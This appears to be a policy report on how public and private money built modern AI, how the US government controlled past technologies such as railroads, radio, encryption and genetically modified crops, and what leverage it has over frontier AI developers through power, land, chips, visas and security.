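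Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military's role in American AI funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funded by Canadian governments and private donors, helped recruit him. In 2004, when few other funders took neural networks seriously, it began a programme on them under his direction. Canada's federal research council also gave his group grants. The National Research Council praises DARPA for this kind of patient public funding, but in this case the United States government did not provide it.

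Companies also kept some of the research going. Yann LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988 and built neural networks that read handwritten digits. He trained an early one on postcodes that the US Postal Service supplied from mail passing through the Buffalo post office. Banks were using later versions to read cheques by the 1990s, so neural networks had paying customers long before the recent boom.

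Researchers also needed far more data. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton published ImageNet, which then held 3.2 million labelled photographs and later grew to more than 14 million. Li has said her early applications for federal grants to build it failed. The 2009 paper credits an NSF grant to one of the other researchers, along with grants from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The team hired people through Amazon's online marketplace to label the pictures. It took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton had built with long-running federal support. Federal money was therefore important to WordNet, on which ImageNet was based, but played only a small part in the ImageNet project itself.

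Training large networks also takes an enormous number of calculations, and graphics chips can do many at once. Nvidia developed its chips for video games with private money. The tools for programming them drew on both public and private funding. Ian Buck and others at Stanford wrote Brook, a language for using graphics chips for general calculations, with support from DARPA, the Energy Department and several companies, including Nvidia. Buck then joined Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, which the company funded itself and released in 2007. DARPA's contribution was early and useful, but Nvidia spent years improving CUDA before it was clear that enough customers would want it.

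AlexNet combined all of this. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest with the network, which they trained at the University of Toronto for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a Canadian university project that used American data and hardware. Within months, Google bought the small company that the three inventors had set up.

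### The transformer and the bet on scale

After AlexNet, companies hired many of the leading researchers and began to produce central ideas of their own. The most important was the transformer, which eight people working at Google published in 2017. Nearly all current language models are based on it. Earlier language networks read text one word at a time, which made training slow. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, using a method called attention to weigh how much each word matters to the others.

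Google paid for this work, and no public grant directly funded it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already introduced attention for translation in 2014 at the University of Montreal, and they acknowledged support from Canada's federal research council and other Canadian public funders.

OpenAI then showed what the design could do with much more computing. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other private donors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In January 2020 its researchers reported that a language model's error fell predictably as they increased the computing used to train it, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. The finding gave investors a reason to fund much larger models, because it let a company estimate what extra spending would achieve.

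A few months later OpenAI published GPT-3, trained on a cluster that Microsoft provided. Training it took about 14,000 times as much arithmetic as training the larger of Google's 2017 transformers, according to the papers on the two models. Private money paid for almost all of this increase in scale.

Federal grants still mattered, though. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published a reinforcement learning method with support from the Navy, DARPA and the Army. By the end of that year Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, and in 2017 he and others there produced a simpler successor, which OpenAI used to train the first version of ChatGPT to give answers that people preferred.

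### The shift in money

Universities released most of the important machine learning models until about 2014, but by 2025 companies were releasing nearly all of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which 87 came from industry, five from partnerships between industry and universities, and one from a university alone. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand for being advanced, historically significant or widely cited, so the list is not exhaustive. It covers the whole world, and American organisations helped develop 50 of the models and Chinese ones 30.

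Cost is an obvious reason for the change. The index's 2024 edition estimated that the computing to train Google's 2017 transformer cost about $900, against $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both released in 2023. These estimates leave out staff and failed experiments. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites an Epoch AI finding that computing costs for training the largest models double every eight months. Gemini Ultra's training run alone would have cost about a third of what NSF spent on its core AI research in fiscal 2024.

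Government spending on AI research has grown over the long run, but company spending has grown far more. The government spent $274 million in 1988, or roughly $750 million in 2025 prices. In fiscal 2025, it spent three to six times that inflation-adjusted amount, depending on how broadly one defines AI research.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For comparison, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the following figures for federal AI research and development.

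| Federal AI research and development | Amount ($ billion) | The four companies' 2026 capital spending per federal dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, actual | 3.9 | $184–189 |
| Fiscal 2025, estimated | 4.2 | $172–177 |
| Fiscal 2026, president's request | 2.8 | $255–262 |

The fiscal 2025 row is the best guide because Congress did not enact the 2026 request. ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations* reports that the administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half, but Congress gave it $8.75 billion. On the 2025 figure, the four companies planned to invest roughly $175 for every federal dollar for AI research.

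That ratio compares different kinds of spending. The federal total covers research and development, including DARPA's and the rest of the Defense Department's. About $2.4 billion went to programmes mainly about AI, and the other $1.8 billion is the AI part of programmes with another main purpose. The National Institutes of Health accounted for 30% of the total, so much of the money went to medical research. According to Federal Budget IQ, earlier reports in the same series left out classified programmes. This one probably does too. The total also excludes government purchases of AI products and tax relief for companies' investments.

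The private figure is capital spending, most of which goes on data centres and the equipment inside them. The companies use these to train models, but also to serve customers, run ordinary cloud computing and rent capacity to other developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the money is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on robotics and satellites, which Quartz noted. Amazon's cloud business accounted for 78.5% of its capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. If that share held in 2026, excluding the rest of Amazon's spending would only lower the overall ratio to between 160 and 165.

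The federal figure may also be too low. In July 2026 the White House said agencies would put $5 billion into AI for science under the Genesis Mission. The effort covers 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The money comes from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, and *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that total federal science funding was set to fall in 2027. Some of the $5 billion may therefore have gone to research anyway. The companies would still spend about 40 times as much as the government if all $5 billion were added to a single year's federal total and only half of the companies' investment were counted as AI.

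Comparing government and company research spending is fairer, though possible only for some companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training. That is more than the federal government spent on unclassified AI research in fiscal 2024, even by the broad definition, and it excludes OpenAI's salaries.

### Ideas, people, infrastructure and scale

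Public funders helped pay for many of the main ideas behind modern AI, including the perceptron, the 1986 work on backpropagation, much of reinforcement learning and the first use of attention in translation. Private laboratories contributed the transformer and the first systematic measurements of how scale affects performance, and Bell Laboratories was important from the start. The US government's share is smaller than the total public share because Canada supported neural network research when it was least fashionable. DARPA's total AI spending also overstates the US contribution, since much of that money went to expert systems and other rule-based programs.

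The case for the government's contribution is at least as strong for the training of researchers. DARPA's funding of Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford produced generations of PhDs, who trained others and took their methods into companies. The founders of OpenAI included Sutskever from Hinton's group in Toronto, Schulman from Berkeley and Andrej Karpathy from Li's group at Stanford. A company probably could not have assembled such a team in 2015 without decades of public spending on universities. But companies paid much better than universities, and grant agencies had little influence over what researchers worked on once they left.

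Government and industry share the credit for AI's infrastructure more evenly. Berkeley engineers developed the FinFET, a type of transistor, with DARPA's support in the late 1990s, and chip makers later adopted it for their most advanced products. American national laboratories did early work on the extreme ultraviolet light that factories now use to print the finest chip patterns, although a group of companies led by Intel took over the funding in 1997. Private companies needed many more years to put these inventions into production.

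Most AI computers are now privately owned. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer at Livermore, has about 44,000 processors of roughly similar power, or less than 0.3% of that total. The private sector can also claim nearly all the credit for scaling. Investors and cloud companies paid for the large training runs and took the risk that bigger models would not be worth the money.

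One can therefore describe AI as a public technology that companies commercialised late. This description explains why so many methods and trained researchers were available when fast chips and large datasets arrived around 2012, and it gives the public a fair moral claim to some of the benefits. But it understates the companies' contribution, because the transformer was a real invention and nobody had shown in advance that scaling would work so well.

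Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described a simple relationship in October 2026, in which the government funds basic research at universities and companies acquire the knowledge and commercialise it. In *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) includes this among several claims that he thinks have fundamental problems. The history of AI gives some reason to agree with him. The Bakers went from a DARPA project to IBM and then to their own company, which took more DARPA money, and LeCun did some of his most important scientific work at a telephone company.

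Buchanan and Collins argue something closer to the other reading, that AI is a private technology with public ancestors. This reading describes today's frontier systems better, because companies designed, paid for and trained them. But "ancestors" makes the public role sound more distant than it was, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT using methods from recent federal grants.

The government's influence over developers depends more on when it paid than on how much it contributed in total. DARPA could change the direction of American robotics research in the 1970s because it was paying for that research at the time.

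## Has the government controlled earlier technologies that it did not create?

Private companies built the American railroads and most of the early radio industry, and the government eventually controlled both. It also restricted encryption that university researchers had invented, though only for about two decades, and it had rules for genetically modified crops before anyone sold them. So a technology's private origin doesn't prevent the government from controlling it. But gaining control of the railroads took most of a century, and control of encryption failed once people could copy the software over the internet.

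| Technology | Commercial use began | Effective federal control | Main legal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | About 1830 | 1906, about 76 years later | Power to set maximum rates |
| Radio broadcasting | 1920 | 1927, less than seven years later | Short licences to use a wavelength |
| Public-key cryptography | Early 1980s | From the start, but mostly gone by 2000 | Export licences |
| Genetically modified crops | 1994 | From 1986–87, before the first sale | Existing laws on plants, pesticides and food |

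These dates involve some judgement. Congress began regulating the railroads in 1887, for example, but its regulator had little power over prices until 1906.

### Railroads

The federal government gave railroad companies 131 million acres of land between 1850 and 1871, according to the Illinois State Museum's *Early Government Aid to the Rails*. In return, the companies carried government traffic at reduced rates, in most cases half the normal rate. *Land Grants for Railroads and Internal Improvements* explains that lines without grants came to accept the same rates, because officials sent traffic by whichever route cost least. The aid got the government a discount on its own traffic but gave it no say in the rates that farmers and other private customers paid.

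Farmers had good reason to complain about the railroads. The companies competed for long-distance traffic between cities, but many had a monopoly on shorter routes, and they gave large shippers rebates that small farmers could not get. Western and southern states tried to regulate the railroads in the 1870s. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate interstate traffic, and in February 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act with support from both parties.

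The act required "reasonable and just" rates, banned rebates and made railroads publish their prices. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which could summon witnesses and demand company papers. But the commission had to go to court to enforce its decisions, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given it the power to set rates. In a dissent that year, Justice John Marshall Harlan complained that the Court had left the commission without "authority to do anything of an effective character". The commission won only one appeal to the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

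The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* calls the law "not very effective" in practice, but counts the annual reports that railroads had to file among its most successful provisions. Kim worries that governments cannot see where AI is going, but the Interstate Commerce Commission could see the railroads' prices quite well and still lacked the legal power to change them.

Congress granted that power in stages. It strengthened the ban on rebates in 1903, and the Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set a maximum rate if it found the existing rate unreasonable after a hearing. Courts could still review the commission's decision.

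The government took control much faster in wartime. The railroads could not cope with military traffic in 1917, and freight piled up. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson (1917) proclaimed that the government would take over the country's railroads at noon two days later. He relied on a clause in a 1916 Army funding law, which Congress had passed while the country was still at peace. The proclamation left the companies' directors and staff in place and offered owners roughly their average operating income for the previous three years. The cost eventually came to just over $1 billion, according to Financial History (2024).

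Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the railroads and knew that the government needed the companies' own managers to direct the more than two million workers. Congress promised to return the lines after the war, and private control resumed on 1 March 1920. The takeover was possible because a law already allowed it, a crisis justified it and nobody could move the tracks elsewhere.

### Radio and the Navy

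The Navy was the largest American user of early radio. It pushed suppliers to improve by specifying equipment better than anything on the market, as FoundSF's *Navy Contracts and Expansion at Federal During World War I* describes. But it did not control the industry. By 1912 the only important American company operating radio services was a subsidiary of the British firm Marconi.

The Radio Act of 1912 required radio stations to have licences and let the president close or take over stations in wartime. When the United States entered World War I in April 1917, the Navy took over 59 commercial stations. *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter Daniels drafted but did not send, argued that radio was "a natural Government monopoly" because signals interfere with each other unless somebody controls all the transmitters.

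Daniels wanted to keep the monopoly after the war, and the Navy bought most of the country's commercial coastal stations without asking Congress. According to the Navy's own account, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), a congressman accused Daniels of forcing a monopoly on the government after a committee had declined to approve one. The purchases backfired, and in January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the bill Daniels needed.

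The Navy then tried persuasion. British Marconi had offered General Electric more than $3 million for 24 of its Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time. In April 1919 two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, asked General Electric's directors not to sell. No law blocked the sale, so the officers appealed to the directors' patriotism, and Bullard told one director that President Wilson was interested in the matter. Nobody examined Wilson's part until 1929, when both Wilson and Bullard were dead, and Howeth has to infer much of it.

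General Electric agreed, which left it with a machine that had cost more than $1 million to develop and had no obvious buyer. The company and the Navy drew up a plan for a new American radio company with a government-backed monopoly. Daniels would not commit without consulting Congress and the cabinet, so General Electric went ahead without his commitment. It bought out the British shareholders in American Marconi and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919. RCA's directors had to be American citizens, foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its shares, and Bullard attended its board meetings for the government.

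The Navy got the American ownership it wanted but soon found that it had little influence over RCA. The government had helped to create the company but had no legal means of making it behave as the Navy expected. RCA wanted to use more than 140 government-owned patents but refused to share its own in return. It also refused to sell vacuum tubes, an essential component, to rival radio operators or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or services. In January 1921 Hooper complained that RCA's staff were increasingly telling the Navy what equipment it could have. RCA relaxed its policy on tubes in 1922, though with conditions that at least one competitor rejected.

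### Licences for broadcasters

Commercial broadcasting began in November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA announced the results of the presidential election. The 1912 law was meant for radio telegraphy, and it failed once broadcasting became popular. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes two decisions that took away most of the commerce secretary's power. In 1923 a court ruled that he had to license anyone who met the law's requirements, and in 1926 another ruled that he could not add conditions of his own.

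Stations then chose whatever wavelengths they liked, and many drowned each other out. Congress responded with the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which created the Federal Radio Commission. When the commission first met on 15 March, it had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths. It removed 41 American stations from channels reserved for Canada, moved another 129 off irregular frequencies, and had new licences in force by 15 June, according to the Federal Radio Commission (1927). The government had regained control in three months with a small staff and borrowed offices, although some interference remained.

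The act gave the government strong control because it let companies use the airwaves without owning them. A broadcasting licence lasted no more than three years, and the commission granted or renewed it only if this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Applicants had to give up any claim to a wavelength based on earlier use. The commission could not censor programmes, but it could choose who broadcast, at what power and at what hours. Its successor later used licences to limit the national networks' control over local stations, and the Supreme Court upheld those rules in 1943.

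Radio also had physical features that made enforcement easy. Few wavelengths were usable, and a station had to reveal itself to reach an audience. Because interference harmed broadcasters, they had a strong reason to want a regulator.

### The attempt to keep encryption research secret

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, and it protects most online shopping and banking. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out its main ideas by 1974, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. Researchers at Stanford and MIT discovered the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1977.

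NSF grants supported both American groups, so the invention was not purely private, but the NSA, which wanted to control the field, had not funded the work. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes several attempts to slow the work's spread. An NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a planned talk by Stanford researchers could break export law, but the researchers gave the talk after consulting the university's lawyers. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application and later lifted it.

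The NSA hoped for a law like the one that made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it existed. It asked the American Council on Education to study the problem, but the council's committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers before publishing. These voluntary reviews began in 1980, and the NSA requested few changes.

That year the NSA also offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every grant proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that NSF should keep funding the field as well. This episode supports the idea that funding brings control, but it also shows that one agency's grant doesn't necessarily give another agency power over the work.

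### Export controls and the Clipper chip

The government had more success controlling products. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign sale and had to name the final customer. Approval could take months. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how these rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and separate foreign and domestic versions of a product were expensive, so many companies sold the weaker export version to everyone.

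Whitfield Diffie was one of the Stanford inventors, and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules. But a panel of 16 experts, many of them former officials, also found in 1996 that export controls were holding back strong encryption in the United States.

Officials measured an encryption system's strength mainly by the length of its key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Under a 1992 deal with industry, companies could easily export certain products with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The government's own standard for unclassified data used 56-bit keys, so trying them all took 65,536 times as much work.

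AT&T announced a telephone with 56-bit encryption in 1992, and officials feared that such phones would defeat wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. It used a stronger 80-bit method designed by the NSA, but federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt calls. Nearly all the written public comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it in 1994 as a voluntary standard. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few customers wanted it. The government could buy Clipper phones for its own use, but no law required anyone else to buy them.

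Software was even harder to control. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without explanation. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. Anyone who bought a copy could recreate the program, but the government did not try to stop the book.

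### Code as speech, and the retreat

FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) notes that courts rarely review export licence decisions. A constitutional challenge was therefore almost the only way to fight one. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online. He sued the government, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment.

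A federal district court agreed with him, and so did an appeals court in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its decision so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. EPIC's *Previous Crypto Policy News* reports that in April 2000 another appeals court ruled in a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. The government can still regulate protected speech to some extent, though, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the old export rules were constitutional.

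The government loosened the rules in steps. In 1998 it lifted the controls on most products with keys of up to 56 bits, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit keys. A bill to remove most of the controls passed five House committees in 1999, and that September the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export widely sold products with keys of any length after a single government review. People who published open-source encryption code only had to notify the Commerce Department. Sales of stronger products to foreign governments could still require a licence.

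Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat to several causes, including the internet, open-source software and the military's own wish to buy secure commercial products. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive cause for plans like Clipper was industry's warning that they would hurt American technology companies' growth abroad. Commercial pressure probably explains the timing better than the court cases do. The White House acted first when Congress was close to changing the law, and so kept the power to write the details.

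### Rules for genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops, whose rules Kim offers as a model for AI, had both public and private origins. Publicly funded university scientists developed the basic methods in the 1970s, and companies such as Monsanto later used them to create most of the modified crops that farmers grow.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set safety rules for genetic engineering experiments, but as a funder it could bind only researchers at institutions that took its money. Companies followed the rules voluntarily. In 1986 the White House divided responsibility for genetically engineered products among three agencies under existing laws. The Agriculture Department would deal with risks to other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency with crops that produce pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with food safety. This system had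 been in place for years when the first genetically modified whole food, a slow-softening tomato, went on sale in 1994.

Kim's point that governments decided who had to show that a crop was safe fits Europe better than the United States. European law requires approval before a genetically modified food is sold, but the FDA has treated most of these foods much like any other since 1992, and safety consultations with it are voluntary. Companies have nearly always consulted it anyway, because buyers want reassurance and the agency can remove unsafe food from the market.

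Seeds also reproduce, which makes mistakes hard to reverse. In 2000, maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed was found in taco shells, and food companies had to recall hundreds of products. Farmers in southern Brazil smuggled in modified soybeans from Argentina and grew so many that the Brazilian government legalised the harvest in 2003.

### What frontier AI has in common with them

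A closed AI model, whose weights the developer keeps secret, resembles a railroad in some ways. It runs in large, expensive data centres that officials can find and whose owners they know, and other businesses come to depend on it. Those data centres are the kind of physical chokepoint that made the 1917 railroad takeover possible. A government that took over an AI company would also depend on its staff, including engineers who could resign, even more than McAdoo depended on the railroads' managers.

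Like radio, AI also needs a scarce resource. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had come to see computing power as "the fulcrum" by about 2020. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China as early as October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Buchanan thought the best objection was that the Commerce Department bureau responsible might be too poorly funded to enforce the rules, though he did not accept it. But chips are private property, and Congress has never declared that companies may use computing power only under a federal licence, as it did with the airwaves. AI models also don't interfere with each other as radio signals do, so developers have less reason than broadcasters to ask for a regulator.

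Published weights are much more like encryption code. Anyone can copy them, and a developer cannot recall them after release. Foreign companies publish weights too, so an American ban would not remove them from the internet. Zimmermann's program ran on an ordinary personal computer, but the largest models need expensive hardware, so chip controls would limit who could run them at full scale. Weights are also long lists of numbers that people cannot read the way they read source code, and neither Bernstein's case nor *Junger* settled whether the First Amendment protects them.

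The encryption rules worked best on companies that sold finished products abroad, and developers of closed models fit that description well. They have offices, customers and revenue to lose. The Commerce Department's 2026 export controls on AI models rely on similar legal power. In the 1990s, though, that power weakened when customers could get comparable products elsewhere and companies could show Congress that they were losing sales.

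Kim would apply the crop model by setting conditions for AI in public services and critical infrastructure, transparency standards for how developers train and test models, and rules for automated decisions about jobs, credit and benefits. Such rules could work for hospitals and banks, which regulators already supervise. A market-entry rule would do less about a model that a developer uses only internally, and would come too late for one whose weights were already public.

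## What do the government and the companies need from each other?

Frontier AI developers need electricity, sites for data centres, chips, foreign researchers and protection from spies, and the federal government controls part of the supply of each. The government needs the companies because they make the models it wants for defence, intelligence and cyber defence, and know most about what those models can do. Federal officials can act quickly on chips and visas. Electricity may be the companies' most urgent need, but federal officials have much less control over it because states, towns and utilities make most of the decisions.

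| What the companies need | Who controls it | How quickly federal officials could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and permits | Mostly states, local governments and utilities; several federal agencies for some projects | At once where a project needs a federal permit, though a court may overrule them |
| Federal land | The Energy, Interior and Defense Departments | At once before a lease; afterwards only as the lease allows |
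| Chips | The Commerce Department for exports; the president for tariffs | Within days |
| Foreign researchers | The Homeland Security and State Departments | Within days for people still abroad; usually more slowly for people already in the country |
| Protection from spies | The FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | At once |

### The demand for power

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has called power the "single biggest constraint" on AI, as Buchanan and Collins note. Anthropic estimated in *Build AI in America* (2025) that AI in the United States would need a total of 50 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in 2028. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Buchanan and Collins, who compare the 50 GW to Argentina's power use, describe it all as new power, but the estimate includes capacity that already existed. Training would take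 20 to 25 GW of the total, and running the finished models would probably take at least as much.

The total now looks about right, or slightly low. Goldman Sachs forecast that demand from all American data centres, including those not used for AI, would rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. By late November 2026, demand had grown by nearly 30% that year, close to the forecast, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). The bank thought another 52 GW of capacity could open in 2028.

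Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips the major makers had sold by 2025 would need about 30 GW worldwide. If half of those chips were in the United States, and AI accounted for all the growth that Goldman expects, American AI would use 50 GW in 2027, a year earlier than Anthropic predicted. The US share of the chips is probably more than half, though, and AI will probably account for only part of the growth.

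Other forecasters expect even more. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts total US capacity of 118 GW in 2030, 52% higher than the firm's forecast seven months earlier. But how much power data centres use today seems uncertain. Quartz (2026) cites 451 Research's figure of 61.8 GW for 2025, twice Goldman's, probably because the two firms count different things.

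Anthropic's forecast for individual sites looks less accurate. The company expected a single training run in 2028 to need a 5 GW data centre. The largest planned site that Epoch AI (2026) tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW for its computing hardware when complete in 2028. Developers can split training between sites, so one refused permit would rarely stop them from training a model.

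### Permits and federal land

Most data centres stand on private land, where federal officials have limited influence. Anthropic lists the approvals a large project may need. State and local zoning can take years. State commissions approve transmission lines, and new lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. Utilities typically need four to six years to connect a power plant to the grid. A project needs a federal environmental review only if it uses federal land or funding, or requires certain federal permits.

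The Trump administration has tried to get data centres built and connected to the grid faster. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. That October Chris Wright, the energy secretary, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to take charge of connecting large users to the interstate transmission grid, a job that states and utilities had mostly handled. But Buchanan and Collins complain that the administration's 2025 budget law sharply cut support for new transmission lines and other energy projects.

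Officials can also suddenly stop a power project that depends on federal approval. On 22 August 2025 the Interior Department halted work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. A federal judge let work resume a month later. Data center developers can avoid the grid by generating power on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but xAI still needed an air permit from the county.

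Local voters may be a bigger obstacle to new data centres than federal agencies, and a federal official who wants something from a developer cannot easily start or stop local opposition. *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* (Gearino, 2026) lists community acceptance among the industry's serious challenges. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres. Democrats won in the November midterms in Texas and Georgia, both major data-centre states, and Reuters expected this to bring more scrutiny of new projects.

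Federal land would give the government more leverage. Anthropic asked it to lease out Defense and Energy Department land, partly because developers there could avoid state and local zoning. These developers would be the government's tenants, and it could attach conditions to their leases. An order President Biden signed on 14 January 2025 would have required companies on federal sites to meet security standards and assess the national security implications of the models they developed there. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, the same month the Energy Department offered private developers four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The government could have kept those conditions even though private companies would have paid for the data centres.

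### Chips and trade

The Commerce Department can act on chip exports almost immediately. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The administration reversed the decision in July, as part of a wider loosening of the controls that Buchanan and Collins blame on heavy industry lobbying. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and in December Trump said it could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, there if the government received 25%.

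Pressure on Nvidia's exports does not necessarily hurt AI developers, because they compete with foreign buyers for scarce chips. Anthropic has publicly supported tight export controls. In 2025, Congress considered a bill to make chip makers serve American customers first, but left it out of the annual defence law.

Officials could pressure developers more directly through tariffs, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres. A future president could narrow that exemption, but doing so would make it more expensive to build AI in the United States.

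Export licences also make it harder for a developer to escape US control by moving abroad. Buchanan and Collins fear that a shortage of American electricity will push companies to build in the Gulf, where a host government could switch off the power. But a data centre there would still need American-designed chips. The Commerce Department must license exports of the best chips to some countries, including the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI announced a large project in 2025.

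### Foreign researchers

Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that about 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. In September 2025, Trump announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa applications, which took effect two days later. His proclamation lets the homeland security secretary exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest. An official could use this power to favour one AI developer over another.

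The H-1B fee matters less to frontier developers than to universities and start-ups. Meta, for example, reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. A rule that took effect in February 2026 also gives better-paid applicants a higher chance in the H-1B lottery, which should help the developers.

The damage to the supply of future researchers is harder to judge. Buchanan and Collins cite a forecast that international enrolment at American universities would fall by 30% to 40% in 2025. The Institute of International Education later found that new enrolments fell by 17% that autumn, which is still a large drop.

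Officials can also use visas against a single institution. On 22 May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security barred Harvard from enrolling foreign students. Harvard sued, and a judge blocked the order the next day. A developer would probably sue just as quickly.

### Protection from spies

Foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal model weights. A thief avoids the cost of training, though running the model still takes expensive hardware. Buchanan and Collins think spies would also want the methods companies use to get more from each chip, and suspect companies guard these less well than the government guarded its nuclear secrets. They want the government to warn companies about foreign hacking, help vet foreign staff and advise on security.

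In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked at a government computing centre and at Microsoft, disagrees about how exposed the companies are. He thinks frontier developers protect their training facilities at least as well as the government protects classified data centres. The case of Linwei Ding counts against this view. Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account for about a year, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026.

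The government could quickly stop sharing warnings. It has already weakened its ability to help, since CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. But if officials left one developer exposed to punish it, China might obtain the weights of a leading American model, which would hurt the government almost as much as the company.

### What the government needs

In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan divided the AI competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them for national security. American companies lead in building models. He fears that the United States will fail at using them for national security, as Britain and France did with the tank, which they invented but Germany learned to use better. He wants someone like Hyman Rickover, the admiral who brought nuclear power to American submarines, to push AI into military work.

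This kind of adoption requires military and intelligence agencies to redesign how they work as well as license the software. Buchanan and Collins expect them to need hands-on help from the companies' engineers. The Pentagon already depended on Anthropic's Claude for some classified work before its dispute with the company in February 2026.

The government also needs to know what new models can do. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* calls major model releases "national security events". The Atlantic Council (2026) called for a new kind of public-private partnership after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Officials can learn some of this by testing models through CAISI, but a developer has usually used a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside sees it.

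The government has also lost people who could judge what the companies tell it. Buchanan estimates that the Biden administration hired more than a thousand AI and technology staff in 2023 and 2024, and he and Collins say many have since left or lost their jobs. The NSA lost its chief AI officer, Vinh Nguyen, whom Buchanan considers one of the best civil servants he worked with. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a programme called Tech Force to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, with help from technology companies.

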